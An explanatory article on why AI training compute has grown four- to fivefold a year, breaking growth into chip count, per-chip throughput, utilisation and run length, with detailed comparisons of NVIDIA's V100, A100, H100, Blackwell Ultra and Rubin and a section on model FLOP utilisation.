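# How faster chips, larger clusters and longer runs have kept AI training compute growing

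## What determines how much computing a training run uses?

Training a neural network, the kind of AI model behind today's chatbots and image generators, means setting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. A computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the result and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process for days or months. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so researchers measure the size of a training run by counting those operations, and they call the total training compute. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that began the current boom in deep learning, took about 5 × 10^17 operations on two graphics cards. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, a billion times as many. Its training run is the largest in a public summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of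 AI models and hardware.

### Operations, chips and number formats

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in floating-point form, a computer version of scientific notation with a sign, some digits and an exponent. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes assignments (storing a value), but estimates of training compute count only the arithmetic. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition after it as one step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, counts that step as two FLOP, to match the way vendors rate their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the usual total covers only the final version of a model and excludes abandoned experiments.

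FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed. It relates to FLOP, the number of operations, as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. Many texts write "FLOPS" for both the number and the speed, which causes a lot of confusion.

Ordinary processors are slow at this work because they do only a few operations at a time, so developers train on accelerators, chips with thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. Google designs its own, the TPU. NVIDIA sells data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), which descend from chips for video games. The three generations that matter most here are the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022).

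A neural network's parameters are stored in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, and most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication. NVIDIA introduced a unit for this operation, the tensor core, with the V100. According to NVIDIA, each tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third in each clock cycle. Each of the 16 numbers in the result takes four multiply-adds, so a tensor core performs 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP, per cycle. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and runs at about 1.5 billion cycles per second, which works out to roughly the 125 TFLOP/s that NVIDIA advertises.

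Speed also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses eight. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, also support FP4, which uses four. Using fewer bits leaves less data to store and move. On the H100, FP8 needs half the storage of the 16-bit formats and has twice the throughput, according to NVIDIA (2022). But fewer bits also reduce range and precision. One of the two FP8 variants, for example, cannot hold a number above about 448. According to NVIDIA's *Floating-Point 8*, if a format represents extreme values badly, the model may learn less well or the run may diverge, with the error growing instead of shrinking. Developers therefore mix formats, using 16 bits or fewer for the heavy matrix calculations and 32 where small errors would do damage.

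A chip's peak throughput is the highest FLOP/s it can reach in a given number format. Data sheets often also list a figure twice as high, which applies only to sparse matrices in which half the entries are zeros in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training does not use such matrices, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

### The compute identity

Four quantities fix the training compute of a run:

**training compute = number of chips × peak throughput per chip × utilisation × run length**

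Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that goes into useful model arithmetic. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Run length is the calendar time from start to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives this equation as one way for regulators to measure a model's training compute. It puts typical utilisation for language models at 20% to 60% and the length of current large runs at two to four months.

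A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 300 TFLOP/s (slightly below an A100's rating), could perform 3 × 10^18 operations a second at full speed. At 40% utilisation, it performs 1.2 × 10^18. A training run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would therefore use about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The equation always holds, because utilisation is defined as the share that makes its two sides equal. A second estimate, which doesn't depend on the hardware, provides a check. For language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments afterwards takes about four more. By this rule, the imaginary run above would be enough to train a model of 100 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens.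 To train a larger model or use more text, a developer has to increase at least one of the four hardware terms.

The two methods usually give similar results. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early attempt to track the growth of training compute, used both wherever it could. AlexNet was trained for between five and six days on two GTX 580 cards, each with a peak of 1.58 TFLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 33%, that gives 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI's direct count of the network's operations gave 4.7 × 10^17.

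Comparing AlexNet with a later run shows where the increase in compute came from. iGPT-L, one version of OpenAI's 2020 model Image GPT, took about 2,500 V100-days (a V100-day is one V100 working for one day). Assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, Epoch AI estimates that the run used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about 16,000 times AlexNet's total. Chip-days rose from 11 to 2,500, a factor of about 230. Peak throughput per chip rose from 1.58 to 125 TFLOP/s, a factor of 79, and utilisation fell slightly. By the figures in Epoch AI's hardware table, the V100 is about ten times as fast as the GTX 580 at 32 bits. The rest of the 79-fold gain, a factor of eight, came from a one-time move to 16-bit numbers on tensor cores.

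### How growth factors combine

Since the four terms multiply, their growth factors multiply too. If a developer doubles the number of chips in one year, buys chips 1.5 times as fast and trains for a third longer, all at the same utilisation, training compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.33, or four. Adding the percentage increases (100, 50 and 33) would suggest a factor of only 2.8, and the error compounds if this growth continues for several years.

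Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In base ten, the logarithms of the three factors are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, which add up to 0.60, the logarithm of four. On this scale, the additional chips account for half of the growth. Researchers divide growth between causes in this way, which is also why they often quote rates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year.

If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it doubles every 12 × log 2 / log *g* months. Growth of 4× a year means doubling every six months, and 5× a year means doubling every 5.2 months. That small difference compounds, so over five years compute grows by a factor of about 1,000 at the first rate and about 3,100 at the second.

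### How fast training compute has grown

For most of the history of machine learning, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 notable systems from 1952 onwards and finds that training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before the deep-learning era. That is about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles roughly every two years. Around 2010 to 2012, the doubling time fell to between four and nine months, though the data show no visible jump in the amount of compute at that point.

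OpenAI's 2018 analysis brought the change to wide attention. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. A two-year doubling time would have produced a sevenfold increase. OpenAI rounded the growth to tenfold per year. It attributed part of the rise to custom hardware, but most of it to larger numbers of chips working in parallel, which researchers kept learning to use and agreed to pay for. Before 2014, most of the results in its sample used one to eight GPUs.

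The 3.4-month figure has proved unreliable as a general rule. As Epoch AI has pointed out, it was based on only about 15 models. The series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and used most of its training compute to simulate games. Epoch AI's later work on the largest models excludes AlphaGo Zero and a sibling, AlphaGo Master, as outliers because those two systems alone were enough to change the trend.

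That later work, from 2024, used three times as many compute estimates as the institute had two years before and found that training compute grew 4× to 5× a year. For notable models of every size (widely cited, record-setting, historically important or heavily used ones), the rate from 2010 to May 2024 was 4.1× a year. For frontier models, defined here as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, it was 5.3× over the whole period, but a single constant rate fits that data poorly. Growth was faster early on and slowed to about 4.2× a year after 2018 (90% confidence interval 3.6× to 4.9×), though the slowdown could have come anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019. Putting the two AlphaGo systems back in the sample lowers the later rate to 3.3×.

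Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the slowdown. Early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to get. Language models slowed in a similar way a little later. Their training compute grew 9.5× a year from 2017 while they were catching up with the largest models in other fields, and growth for the biggest of them slowed to about 5× a year after mid-2020, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-3.

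Growth since GPT-3 supports the range of 4× to 5× a year. GPT-3, from May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. At 4× a year, the largest model of March 2023 would have needed 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 5× a year, 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, took 2 × 10^25. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, growth averaged about 4.3× a year.

The newest figure, 5× a year, is at the upper end. It comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, and describes growth in the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. *Trends in AI* equates this rate to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and shows the trend among the five largest models rising roughly 10,000-fold. The figure is compatible with the 4.2× estimate, which covers the ten largest models of any kind since 2018, and its 90% interval of 4× to 6× overlaps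 with the interval for that estimate.

### The gap between compute and chips

Chips have improved much more slowly. The performance of machine-learning hardware in 16-bit arithmetic has risen 36% a year, according to Epoch AI. Compounded over five years, the rates compare as follows.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit chip performance | 1.36× | 2.3 years | 4.7× |
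| Training compute, frontier models of all kinds after 2018 | 4.2× | 5.8 months | 1,300× |
| Training compute, frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 3,100× |

A developer who switched to newer chips as they came out, but kept the same number of chips and ran them equally well for the same number of days, would have had 4.7 times as much compute after five years. Staying on the frontier required 1,300 times as much on the lower trend and 3,100 times as much on the higher one. Faster chips alone fell short by a factor of about 280 on the lower trend and about 670 on the higher one.

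The figure of 1.36× a year arguably understates how much chips have improved, because it holds the number format fixed and so leaves out the gains from tensor cores and shorter formats. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that moving from FP32 to 16-bit tensor cores adds a further factor of ten. If all of that gain fell within the five years, chips would account for 47× growth, and a factor of 67 would remain unexplained on the higher trend. This overstates the chips' contribution since 2020, because FP32 was typical mainly of models from before 2019 and most large developers had already switched. For chips used in frontier runs since 2018, Epoch AI finds growth of 1.41× a year, or 5.6× over five years, which is still only a small part of the total growth.

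The compute side of the comparison is less certain because leading developers often don't disclose what they used, and outsiders then have to work from second-hand reports of chips and dates. Epoch AI gives its best-documented estimates a 90% error margin of a factor of three, and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's, a factor of about 31. Random errors largely cancel out in a trend over many models. A bias shared by all the estimates would not cancel out, but only a huge one would affect the comparison. If every recent estimate were three times too high, measured growth of 5× a year over five years would really be 4× a year, and the chips would still fall short by a factor of 220.

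The demand side of this comparison counts only compute that developers obtained and used for their largest models, so the gap between the two growth rates does not by itself show a chip shortage. The gap would exist even if every buyer had found as many chips as it wanted. Epoch AI's November 2026 overview of AI chips is addressing the separate question of whether chips are scarce when it refers to demand outstripping supply.

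For training compute to grow 5× a year, the other three terms of the identity had to grow by a combined factor of about 3.7 every year. Higher utilisation could add little to this. A run that already gets 40% of its chips' peak performance would gain a factor of 2.5 by reaching 100%, which is less than one year's required growth. Nearly all the remaining growth therefore had to come from more chips and longer runs.

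## How much faster is an H100 than an A100 or a V100, and why?

In 16-bit arithmetic, long the standard for training large models, an H100 has a peak throughput of 989 TFLOP/s. An A100 reaches 312 and a V100 reaches 125, so the H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100 and 7.9 times as fast as the V100. NVIDIA has advertised gains of 6×, 9× and 30× over the A100, but those figures include the effects of shorter number formats, faster networks and workloads that suit the newer chip.

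### Peak throughput from the parts

A GPU contains many copies of one processor block, which NVIDIA calls a streaming multiprocessor, or SM. Each block has several tensor cores, some ordinary arithmetic units and a small amount of fast memory. The chip's peak operations per second is the number of blocks times the tensor cores in each, times the multiply-adds a tensor core completes per clock cycle, times the clock rate, times two, because a multiply-add counts as two operations.

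| | V100 | A100 | H100 (SXM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor blocks | 80 | 108 | 132 |
| Tensor cores per block | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16-bit multiply-adds per tensor core per cycle | 64 | 256 | 512 |
| Clock rate (GHz) | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Peak 16-bit throughput (TFLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 |

NVIDIA (2020) gives all the V100 and A100 figures. For the A100, 108 × 4 × 256 × 2 × 1.41 billion comes to 312 trillion operations a second.

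NVIDIA had not settled the H100's clock rate when it announced the chip in 2022, and gave only a rounded peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s. Its current data sheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16 bits for sparse matrices. The figure for dense matrices is half that, 989 TFLOP/s, which implies a clock rate of 1.83 GHz. That is 1.3 times the A100's rate, the same factor that NVIDIA (2022) attributed to the faster clock.

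Dividing each chip's figures by those of an earlier chip shows where the speed came from.

| | Blocks | Rate per block | Clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 1.35× | 2× | 0.92× | 2.5× |
| A100 to H100 | 1.22× | 2× | 1.30× | 3.2× |
| V100 to H100 | 1.65× | 4× | 1.20× | 7.9× |

On a logarithmic scale, the higher rate per block accounts for about two-thirds of the gain and the larger number of blocks for about a quarter. Clock speed accounts for less than a tenth, and it fell between the V100 and the A100.

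Epoch AI dates the V100 to June 2017, the A100 to May 2020 and the H100 to September 2022. The 7.9× gain from the V100 to the H100 over those five and a quarter years works out to 1.48× a year, or a doubling every 21 months. Speed grew 37% a year from the V100 to the A100 and 63% a year from the A100 to the H100.

A small part of the speedup from the A100 to the H100 came from enabling a larger share of the chip's blocks. The full A100 design has 128 blocks, of which NVIDIA enables 108, and the full H100 design has 144, of which it enables 132. Chipmakers commonly leave some blocks disabled so that they can sell chips with a few faulty ones. If NVIDIA had enabled the same share of blocks on both chips, the number of enabled blocks would have risen by 12.5% instead of 22%.

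### More transistors on the same area

NVIDIA could not get this speed by making the chips bigger, because the machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only a limited area at once. Epoch AI puts that limit at 858 square millimetres for the newest machines. The V100 was already close to it at 815 square millimetres, and the A100 (826) and H100 (814) are about the same size.

Finer manufacturing allowed NVIDIA to fit more transistors into that area. The V100 has 21.1 billion, the A100 54.2 billion and the H100 80 billion. TSMC made the three chips with processes it calls 12 nm, 7 nm and 4N, though such names no longer correspond to the size of any one feature on the chip.

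From the V100 to the A100, the number of transistors rose 2.6-fold and peak throughput rose 2.5-fold, so arithmetic per transistor did not increase. Some of the new transistors went into the chip's largest cache, a store of fast memory that reduces how often the chip has to use its slower main memory. The cache grew from 6 to 40 megabytes. From the A100 to the H100, transistors rose only 1.5-fold while throughput rose 3.2-fold. A faster clock explains part of the difference. The rest is a 1.7-fold increase in arithmetic per transistor in each cycle, which came from the chip's design. The cache grew by only a quarter, to 50 megabytes.

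### Larger matrix instructions

Each generation doubled the rate per block by using tensor cores that handle larger pieces of a matrix at once. The A100 has four tensor cores per block, half as many as the V100, but each does four times as much work per cycle. The H100 also has four per block, and each does twice as much work per cycle as one in the A100.

Doing more arithmetic per instruction saves energy, and energy limits how much a chip can do, because all the power it draws turns into heat that a cooling system must remove. Before a GPU can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, gives figures for an old 45 nm process, on which those steps use about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a single 16-bit multiply-add uses only 1.5. If a chip issues one instruction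 per multiply-add, 95% of this energy therefore goes to overhead.

The V100's matrix instruction performs 64 multiply-adds for 110 picojoules and incurs the instruction overhead only once, which cuts that overhead to about 21% of the total energy. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*) put the overhead of NVIDIA's current GPUs at about 11%. Still larger instructions could save at most that 11%, so they cannot repeat the earlier gain.

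Multiplying matrices in larger blocks also lets the chip do more operations with each number it fetches. When two *n* × *n* blocks are multiplied, each number is used in *n* multiplications, so doubling *n* halves the fetching per operation. NVIDIA says better data handling in the H100's tensor cores saves up to 30% of the power used to deliver numbers to them.

### New number formats

Each of these chips also introduced faster number formats. The V100's tensor cores took FP16 inputs, which cover a narrow range of values, so very small numbers can round to zero during training. The A100 added BF16, which runs at the same speed as FP16 but gives more of its 16 bits to the exponent. BF16 has fewer significant digits than FP32 but covers roughly the same range, so more models train reliably at the 16-bit rate.

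The A100 also introduced TF32, a 19-bit format for programs written for FP32. The tensor core reads ordinary 32-bit numbers and drops some of their digits before multiplying, but keeps the full range of FP32. This gives 156 TFLOP/s without any change to the program, ten times the V100's FP32 speed. Only part of that gain comes from better hardware, because TF32 is less precise. In true FP32, which runs on its ordinary arithmetic units, the A100 is only 1.25 times as fast as the V100.

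The H100 introduced support for FP8, an 8-bit number format that raises the chip's peak speed to 1,979 TFLOP/s. FP8 has two variants, one with more precision and one with more range. NVIDIA's software monitors the values each layer of a network produces, rescales them to fit the available range, and switches between FP8 and 16-bit formats as needed.

Shorter numbers are faster mainly because multiplying them takes much less circuitry. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Most of a floating-point multiplier's circuitry handles the significant digits. FP32 has 24 of these in binary and FP16 has 11, so an FP32 multiplier should need about 4.8 times as much circuitry, the square of that ratio. In Dally's 2023 figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier occupies 7,700 square micrometres and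 a 16-bit one 1,640, a ratio of 4.7.

But switching from 16-bit to eight-bit numbers only doubles the H100's speed. The resources needed to store and move numbers fall in proportion to their length, not its square, and the chip still adds up the products in 16 or 32 bits to limit rounding errors.

### Dally's breakdown of the thousandfold gain

Dally's 2023 talk covered a longer period, from the K20X of 2012, with 3.94 TFLOP/s, to the H100, with 4,000 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA's account of the talk, *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), uses a popular name for this trend, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the 2026 lecture, Dally extended the comparison to Blackwell, for a total gain of about 5,000-fold.

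| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Finer manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies sold as one GPU | none | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

On a logarithmic scale, number formats and instructions account for more than three-quarters of the thousandfold gain in this breakdown. Manufacturing accounts for only 13%, even though NVIDIA moved from a 28 nm process to a 5 nm one over the decade. Dally argues that Moore's law has largely ended and that chip designers have had to make up the difference.

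The thousandfold figure is for inference, or running a finished model, and it compares 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X with sparse eight-bit arithmetic on the H100. Without sparsity, the gain is 500×, or 250× if the H100 trains at 16 bits. When both chips use 32-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's figures make the H100 only about 17 times as fast as the K20X, a gain of 33% per year over ten years.

Dally's factor for manufacturing is also small because he measures performance per watt, which counts the energy a finer process saves on each operation but not the room it makes for more operations. From the V100 to the H100 alone, the number of transistors on the same area rose 3.8-fold. NVIDIA needed those transistors to build the larger tensor cores, so some of the gain that Dally attributes to complex instructions would have been impossible on the older process. Epoch AI gives manufacturing more weight,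 naming both rising transistor counts and specialised design as the causes of faster AI chips.

### What grew more slowly

Arithmetic improved faster than the parts of the system that supply it with data and power.

| | V100 | A100 (40 GB) | H100 (SXM) | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit throughput (TFLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 7.9× |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 1,555 | 3,350 | 3.7× |
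| NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | 300 | 600 | 900 | 3.0× |
| Maximum rated power (W) | 300 | 400 | 700 | 2.3× |
| 16-bit TFLOP/s per watt | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.41 | 3.4× |

NVLink is NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from and write to its main memory, which sits beside the processor in the same package. To run at full speed, a V100 has to perform at least 139 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory, compared with 200 for an A100 and 295 for an H100.

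Whether a calculation does that much work per byte depends on the size of its matrices. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes 2*n*³ operations. Reading both at 16 bits and writing the result moves 6*n*² bytes, so the multiplication does *n*/3 operations per byte. In principle, a V100 therefore reaches its peak once *n* exceeds about 420, while an H100 needs about 890. Large language models have matrices several thousand numbers wide, which is enough for either chip. But many smaller steps in training do little arithmetic per byte, and on those an H100 is closer to 3.7× than 7.9× as fast as a V100. These steps are one reason training runs fall well short of peak throughput.

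Fetching data takes energy as well as time. In Dally's 2023 figures, reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, reading it from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit takes 5, and multiplying it by another number takes 3.7. Larger caches and larger tensor cores help by keeping numbers close to where the chip uses them.

In the table, the 7.9× gain also splits into 3.4× more operations per watt and 2.3× more watts. NVIDIA could have chosen a different balance, and did so for the PCIe version of the H100, a card that fits ordinary servers, with 114 blocks enabled and a limit of 350 W. Epoch AI lists its 16-bit peak at about 760 TFLOP/s, which is 77% of the SXM version's peak for half the power. NVIDIA's H100 whitepaper puts the card's delivered performance on a set of ten applications at 65% of the SXM version's. Buyers of the SXM version therefore accept lower efficiency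 in return for more speed per chip.

### The advertised 6×, 9× and 30×

NVIDIA derived its sixfold gain over the A100 by multiplying four factors: 1.22 for the number of blocks, 2 for the faster tensor cores, 2 for FP8 and 1.3 for the clock. This compares the H100's FP8 rate with the A100's 16-bit rate, so only developers whose models train well in FP8 can get the full gain in peak throughput. A developer who trains at 16 bits on both chips gets a 3.2× gain, the product of the other three factors.

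Sparsity can also give a sixfold gain. The H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s for sparse 16-bit matrices is 6.3 times the A100's ordinary rate, and its sparse FP8 figure of 3,958 is nearly 13 times that rate. To reach the sparse speed, at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix must be zero, so that the tensor core can skip them. NVIDIA's method is to train a network normally, set half its parameters to zero and then train it a little more to recover lost accuracy. This speeds up the finished model but not the original training run. In 2020 NVIDIA described sparse training without a loss of accuracy as "an active research area".

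The 9× figure is NVIDIA's projection for training a mixture-of-experts model with 395 billion parameters, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. This workload depends heavily on the network between chips. Each sub-network is on a different GPU, so the roughly 8,000 chips have to exchange data constantly. The H100s also had an extra NVLink network linking up to 256 GPUs, which was not yet on sale when NVIDIA published the claim. A chart in a copy of NVIDIA's data sheet shows about 5× for H100s without that network and 9× with it. For GPT-3, a more conventional model, it shows 4×. That figure is also a projection, and it includes the effects of FP8 and a newer generation of network as well as the faster chip.

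The 30× figure doesn't apply to training. It is for a chatbot with 530 billion parameters that reads 128 tokens and writes 20 under a strict time limit. A GPU answers requests more efficiently in one batch than one by one, but a larger batch takes longer to finish. With a limit of one second, NVIDIA put 60 requests in a batch on the H100s and only four on the A100s. With a limit of 1.5 or two seconds, the H100s could take 64 and the A100s eight. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from the one-second limit, which the A100s could barely meet.

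Measured results can also mislead if software improved between the tests. Dally's 2023 slides show H100s up to 6.7 times as fast as the first A100 entries in MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training. By then, better software alone had made A100s up to 2.5 times as fast as in those entries.

### Flagship chips and the average trend

The 16-bit throughput of NVIDIA's flagship chips grew 48% a year from the V100 to the H100, compared with Epoch AI's average of 36% across AI chips. Throughput rose 7.9× over those five and a quarter years, whereas it would have grown fivefold at the average rate.

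The flagships' extra speed came from their tensor cores, which NVIDIA expanded faster than the rest of the chip. Epoch AI's data separates 16-bit arithmetic on ordinary units from 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, and treats the tensor cores as an improvement on top of the 36% trend. On their ordinary units, the V100, A100 and H100 reach about 31, 78 and 130 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. That is growth of about 31% a year, slightly below the average, so the top chips are not pulling away from the rest on this measure.

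The V100's tensor cores ran 16-bit calculations eight times as fast as its ordinary units ran 32-bit (FP32) ones. The ratio doubled to 16 on the A100 and was about 15 on the H100, where NVIDIA also doubled the number of FP32 units in each block. Epoch AI found an average ratio of about eight across all the chips in its 2023 study.

In the study, memory bandwidth doubled about every four years on average, but from the V100 to the H100 it doubled every 2.8 years. FP32 operations per watt doubled every three years on average, and 16-bit operations per watt doubled at the same pace from the V100 to the H100. Clock rates showed no significant trend over the whole period, so the H100's 1.3-fold increase looks like an exception.

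Such averages also depend on which chips are in the sample. The 2023 study used 47 accelerators, while Epoch AI's current database covers more than 180, including chips with no documented use in training a notable model. Epoch AI's figure for chips in frontier runs, 1.41× a year, is closer to what the largest developers experienced. It is lower than the flagships' 1.48× partly because developers keep using older chips for some time after a new one comes out.

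### Blackwell and Rubin

With Blackwell, NVIDIA overcame the limit on chip area by joining two large dies in one package and selling them as a single GPU. Dally said of this in his 2026 lecture, "We kind of cheated a little bit." The fastest version, Blackwell Ultra, came out in August 2025. It has 208 billion transistors and 160 blocks, according to BrainAI Pro's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025), a summary of NVIDIA's technical description.

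The table below gives peak throughput without sparsity, in TFLOP/s, for each chip and format.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 (SXM) | Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary units | 15.7 | 19.5 | 67 | 80 |
| TF32 | none | 156 | 495 | about 1,200 |
| FP16 or BF16, tensor cores | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 |
| FP8 | none | none | 1,979 | 5,000 |
| FP4 | none | none | none | 15,000 |

At 16 bits, Blackwell Ultra is 2.5 times as fast as the H100. It also has 2.6 times as many transistors, so throughput per transistor did not improve, and each of its two dies is only about 1.26 times as fast as an H100. The two chips are three years apart, so the speedup is 37% a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's average. The ratio is also 2.5 at FP8, based on NVIDIA's conference slides (2025), which list 360,000 TFLOP/s for FP8 training on a rack of 72 GPUs.

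The larger gains come from NVIDIA's four-bit format, NVFP4. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so the format gives each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor that fits those values to the group's range. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell Ultra runs three times as fast in NVFP4 as in FP8. Going from eight bits to four would normally only double the speed. Part of the additional gain came from replacing other hardware on the chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that NVIDIA removed many of the 64-bit units that scientific simulations need and used the space for four- and six-bit arithmetic. Memory bandwidth stayed at 8,000 GB/s, the same as on the original Blackwell.

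Comparing chips across number formats makes progress look much faster than it was. Peak throughput rose 120-fold from the V100 at 16 bits to Blackwell Ultra at four bits, but only 20-fold with both chips at 16 bits. Training can now use some of the extra speed of four-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA reports that in a benchmark that trains a language model with 405 billion parameters, 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs finished up to 4.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation), partly because they used the four-bit format NVFP4.

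A new chip's speed takes a while to show up in finished models. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, notes that Microsoft had its first rack of Blackwell GPUs running in October 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, trained partly on such chips, in December 2025 and a model trained entirely on them in February 2026.

NVIDIA presented Rubin, Blackwell's successor, in January 2026. Its speed should also be compared with that of earlier chips in the same number format. NVIDIA's headline figure of 50,000 TFLOP/s in NVFP4 is for inference. Its figure for training is 35,000 TFLOP/s, which is 2.3 times Blackwell Ultra's rate in the same format.

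## How much of a chip's advertised speed does a training run get?

Large training runs usually use between a fifth and a little over half of their chips' peak throughput for useful arithmetic. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024, at about 41% of peak on 16,384 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A chip comes close to its rated speed only while it multiplies large matrices without a break, but a training run also has to move data in and out of memory, exchange results between chips and recover from failures.

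### How to measure utilisation

Google researchers introduced the standard measure in their 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, compares a run's actual speed with the speed it would reach if every chip worked at its peak the whole time:

**MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s of all the chips**

A developer needs only the training speed and the model's dimensions to calculate model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software often displays is a different quantity. It can stay high while a chip waits for data, whereas MFU drops, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026).

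The FLOP per token come from the rule that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. A third of this is in the forward pass through the network and the rest is in the backward pass, because the backward pass uses two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. The first computes how the error depends on a layer's parameters. The second computes how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to calculate the adjustments to the previous layer.

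The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with others in the text. These comparisons multiply token representations by each other rather than by parameters, so the parameter count doesn't reflect the computation they require. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives a fuller formula, which adds 12 × layers × width × sequence length to the FLOP per token, where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model.

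Meta's LLaMA 65B (2023), for example, was trained on 2,048 A100s at about 380 tokens per second per GPU. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 65 billion parameters needs 390 billion FLOP per token. At 380 tokens per second, each GPU performed 148 TFLOP/s, or 47.5% of the A100's peak of 312. Including attention, which adds about 4% to the operations, gives the 49.5% that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates. At this speed, the cluster needed 21 days to process 1.4 trillion tokens.

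Meta trained LLaMA 65B on sequences of 2,048 tokens. If the sequences were 64 times as long, like those Meta used late in the training of Llama 3.1, attention would take more than twice as many operations as everything else in the model. The short rule therefore works only for short sequences. For mixture-of-experts models, the rule should count only the parameters that each token uses.

Some published figures are higher than MFU because they include repeated work. A chip has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass, and they may not fit in its memory. Developers can discard them and compute them again, which adds a second forward pass. The chip then performs about eight operations per parameter and token instead of the six that training requires. MFU counts only those six, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chip performs.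 PaLM trained on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips with a hardware utilisation of 57.8% and an MFU of 46.2%, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026).

Recomputing all intermediate results adds 30% to 40% to the computing time. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) recommends recomputing only those that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. Combined with a better way of dividing the results among chips, this cut the extra time per layer from 36% to 2% for models with 530 billion and one trillion parameters. Training as a whole sped up by about 30%.

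### Waiting for memory

Matrix multiplication itself falls short of the advertised peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) quotes a benchmark in which the fastest matrix multiplication on an H100 reached about 794 TFLOP/s, or 80% of the advertised 989. Heat can also reduce speed slightly. The speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 run varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs adjusted their clocks in the midday heat.

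Steps that do little arithmetic on each number lose much more of the chip's advertised speed. To reach its 16-bit peak, a V100 needs 139 operations per byte moved to or from memory, an A100 needs 200 and an H100 needs 295. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of any step that does fewer. The table shows the effect on a step that performs 100 operations per byte.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
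| Speed (TFLOP/s) | 90 | 156 | 335 |
| Share of peak | 72% | 50% | 34% |

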